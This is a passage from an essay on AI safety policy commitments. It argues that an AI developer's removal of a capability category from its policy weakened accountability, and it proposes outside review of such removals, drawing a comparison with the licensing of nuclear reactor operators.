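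Anthropic did lose a public reminder of unfinished work when it removed the category from its policy. Two months later, its Mythos Preview model did well in the simulated network attack described earlier. If the category had still been in the policy, outsiders could have asked why the threshold was still unclear when the model plainly had the ability. The difficulty of defining a threshold was a good reason to set a provisional one, much as developers have applied safeguards against biological weapons before they were sure that a model needed them.

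A company could reduce suspicion about changes like this by publishing a specific reason for each commitment it removes and having an outside reviewer assess that reason before the change takes effect. American reactor operators already work under a stricter rule. An operator can argue, sometimes correctly, that a limit is tighter than necessary, but the limits are part of its licence, so it has to convince the regulator before changing them.
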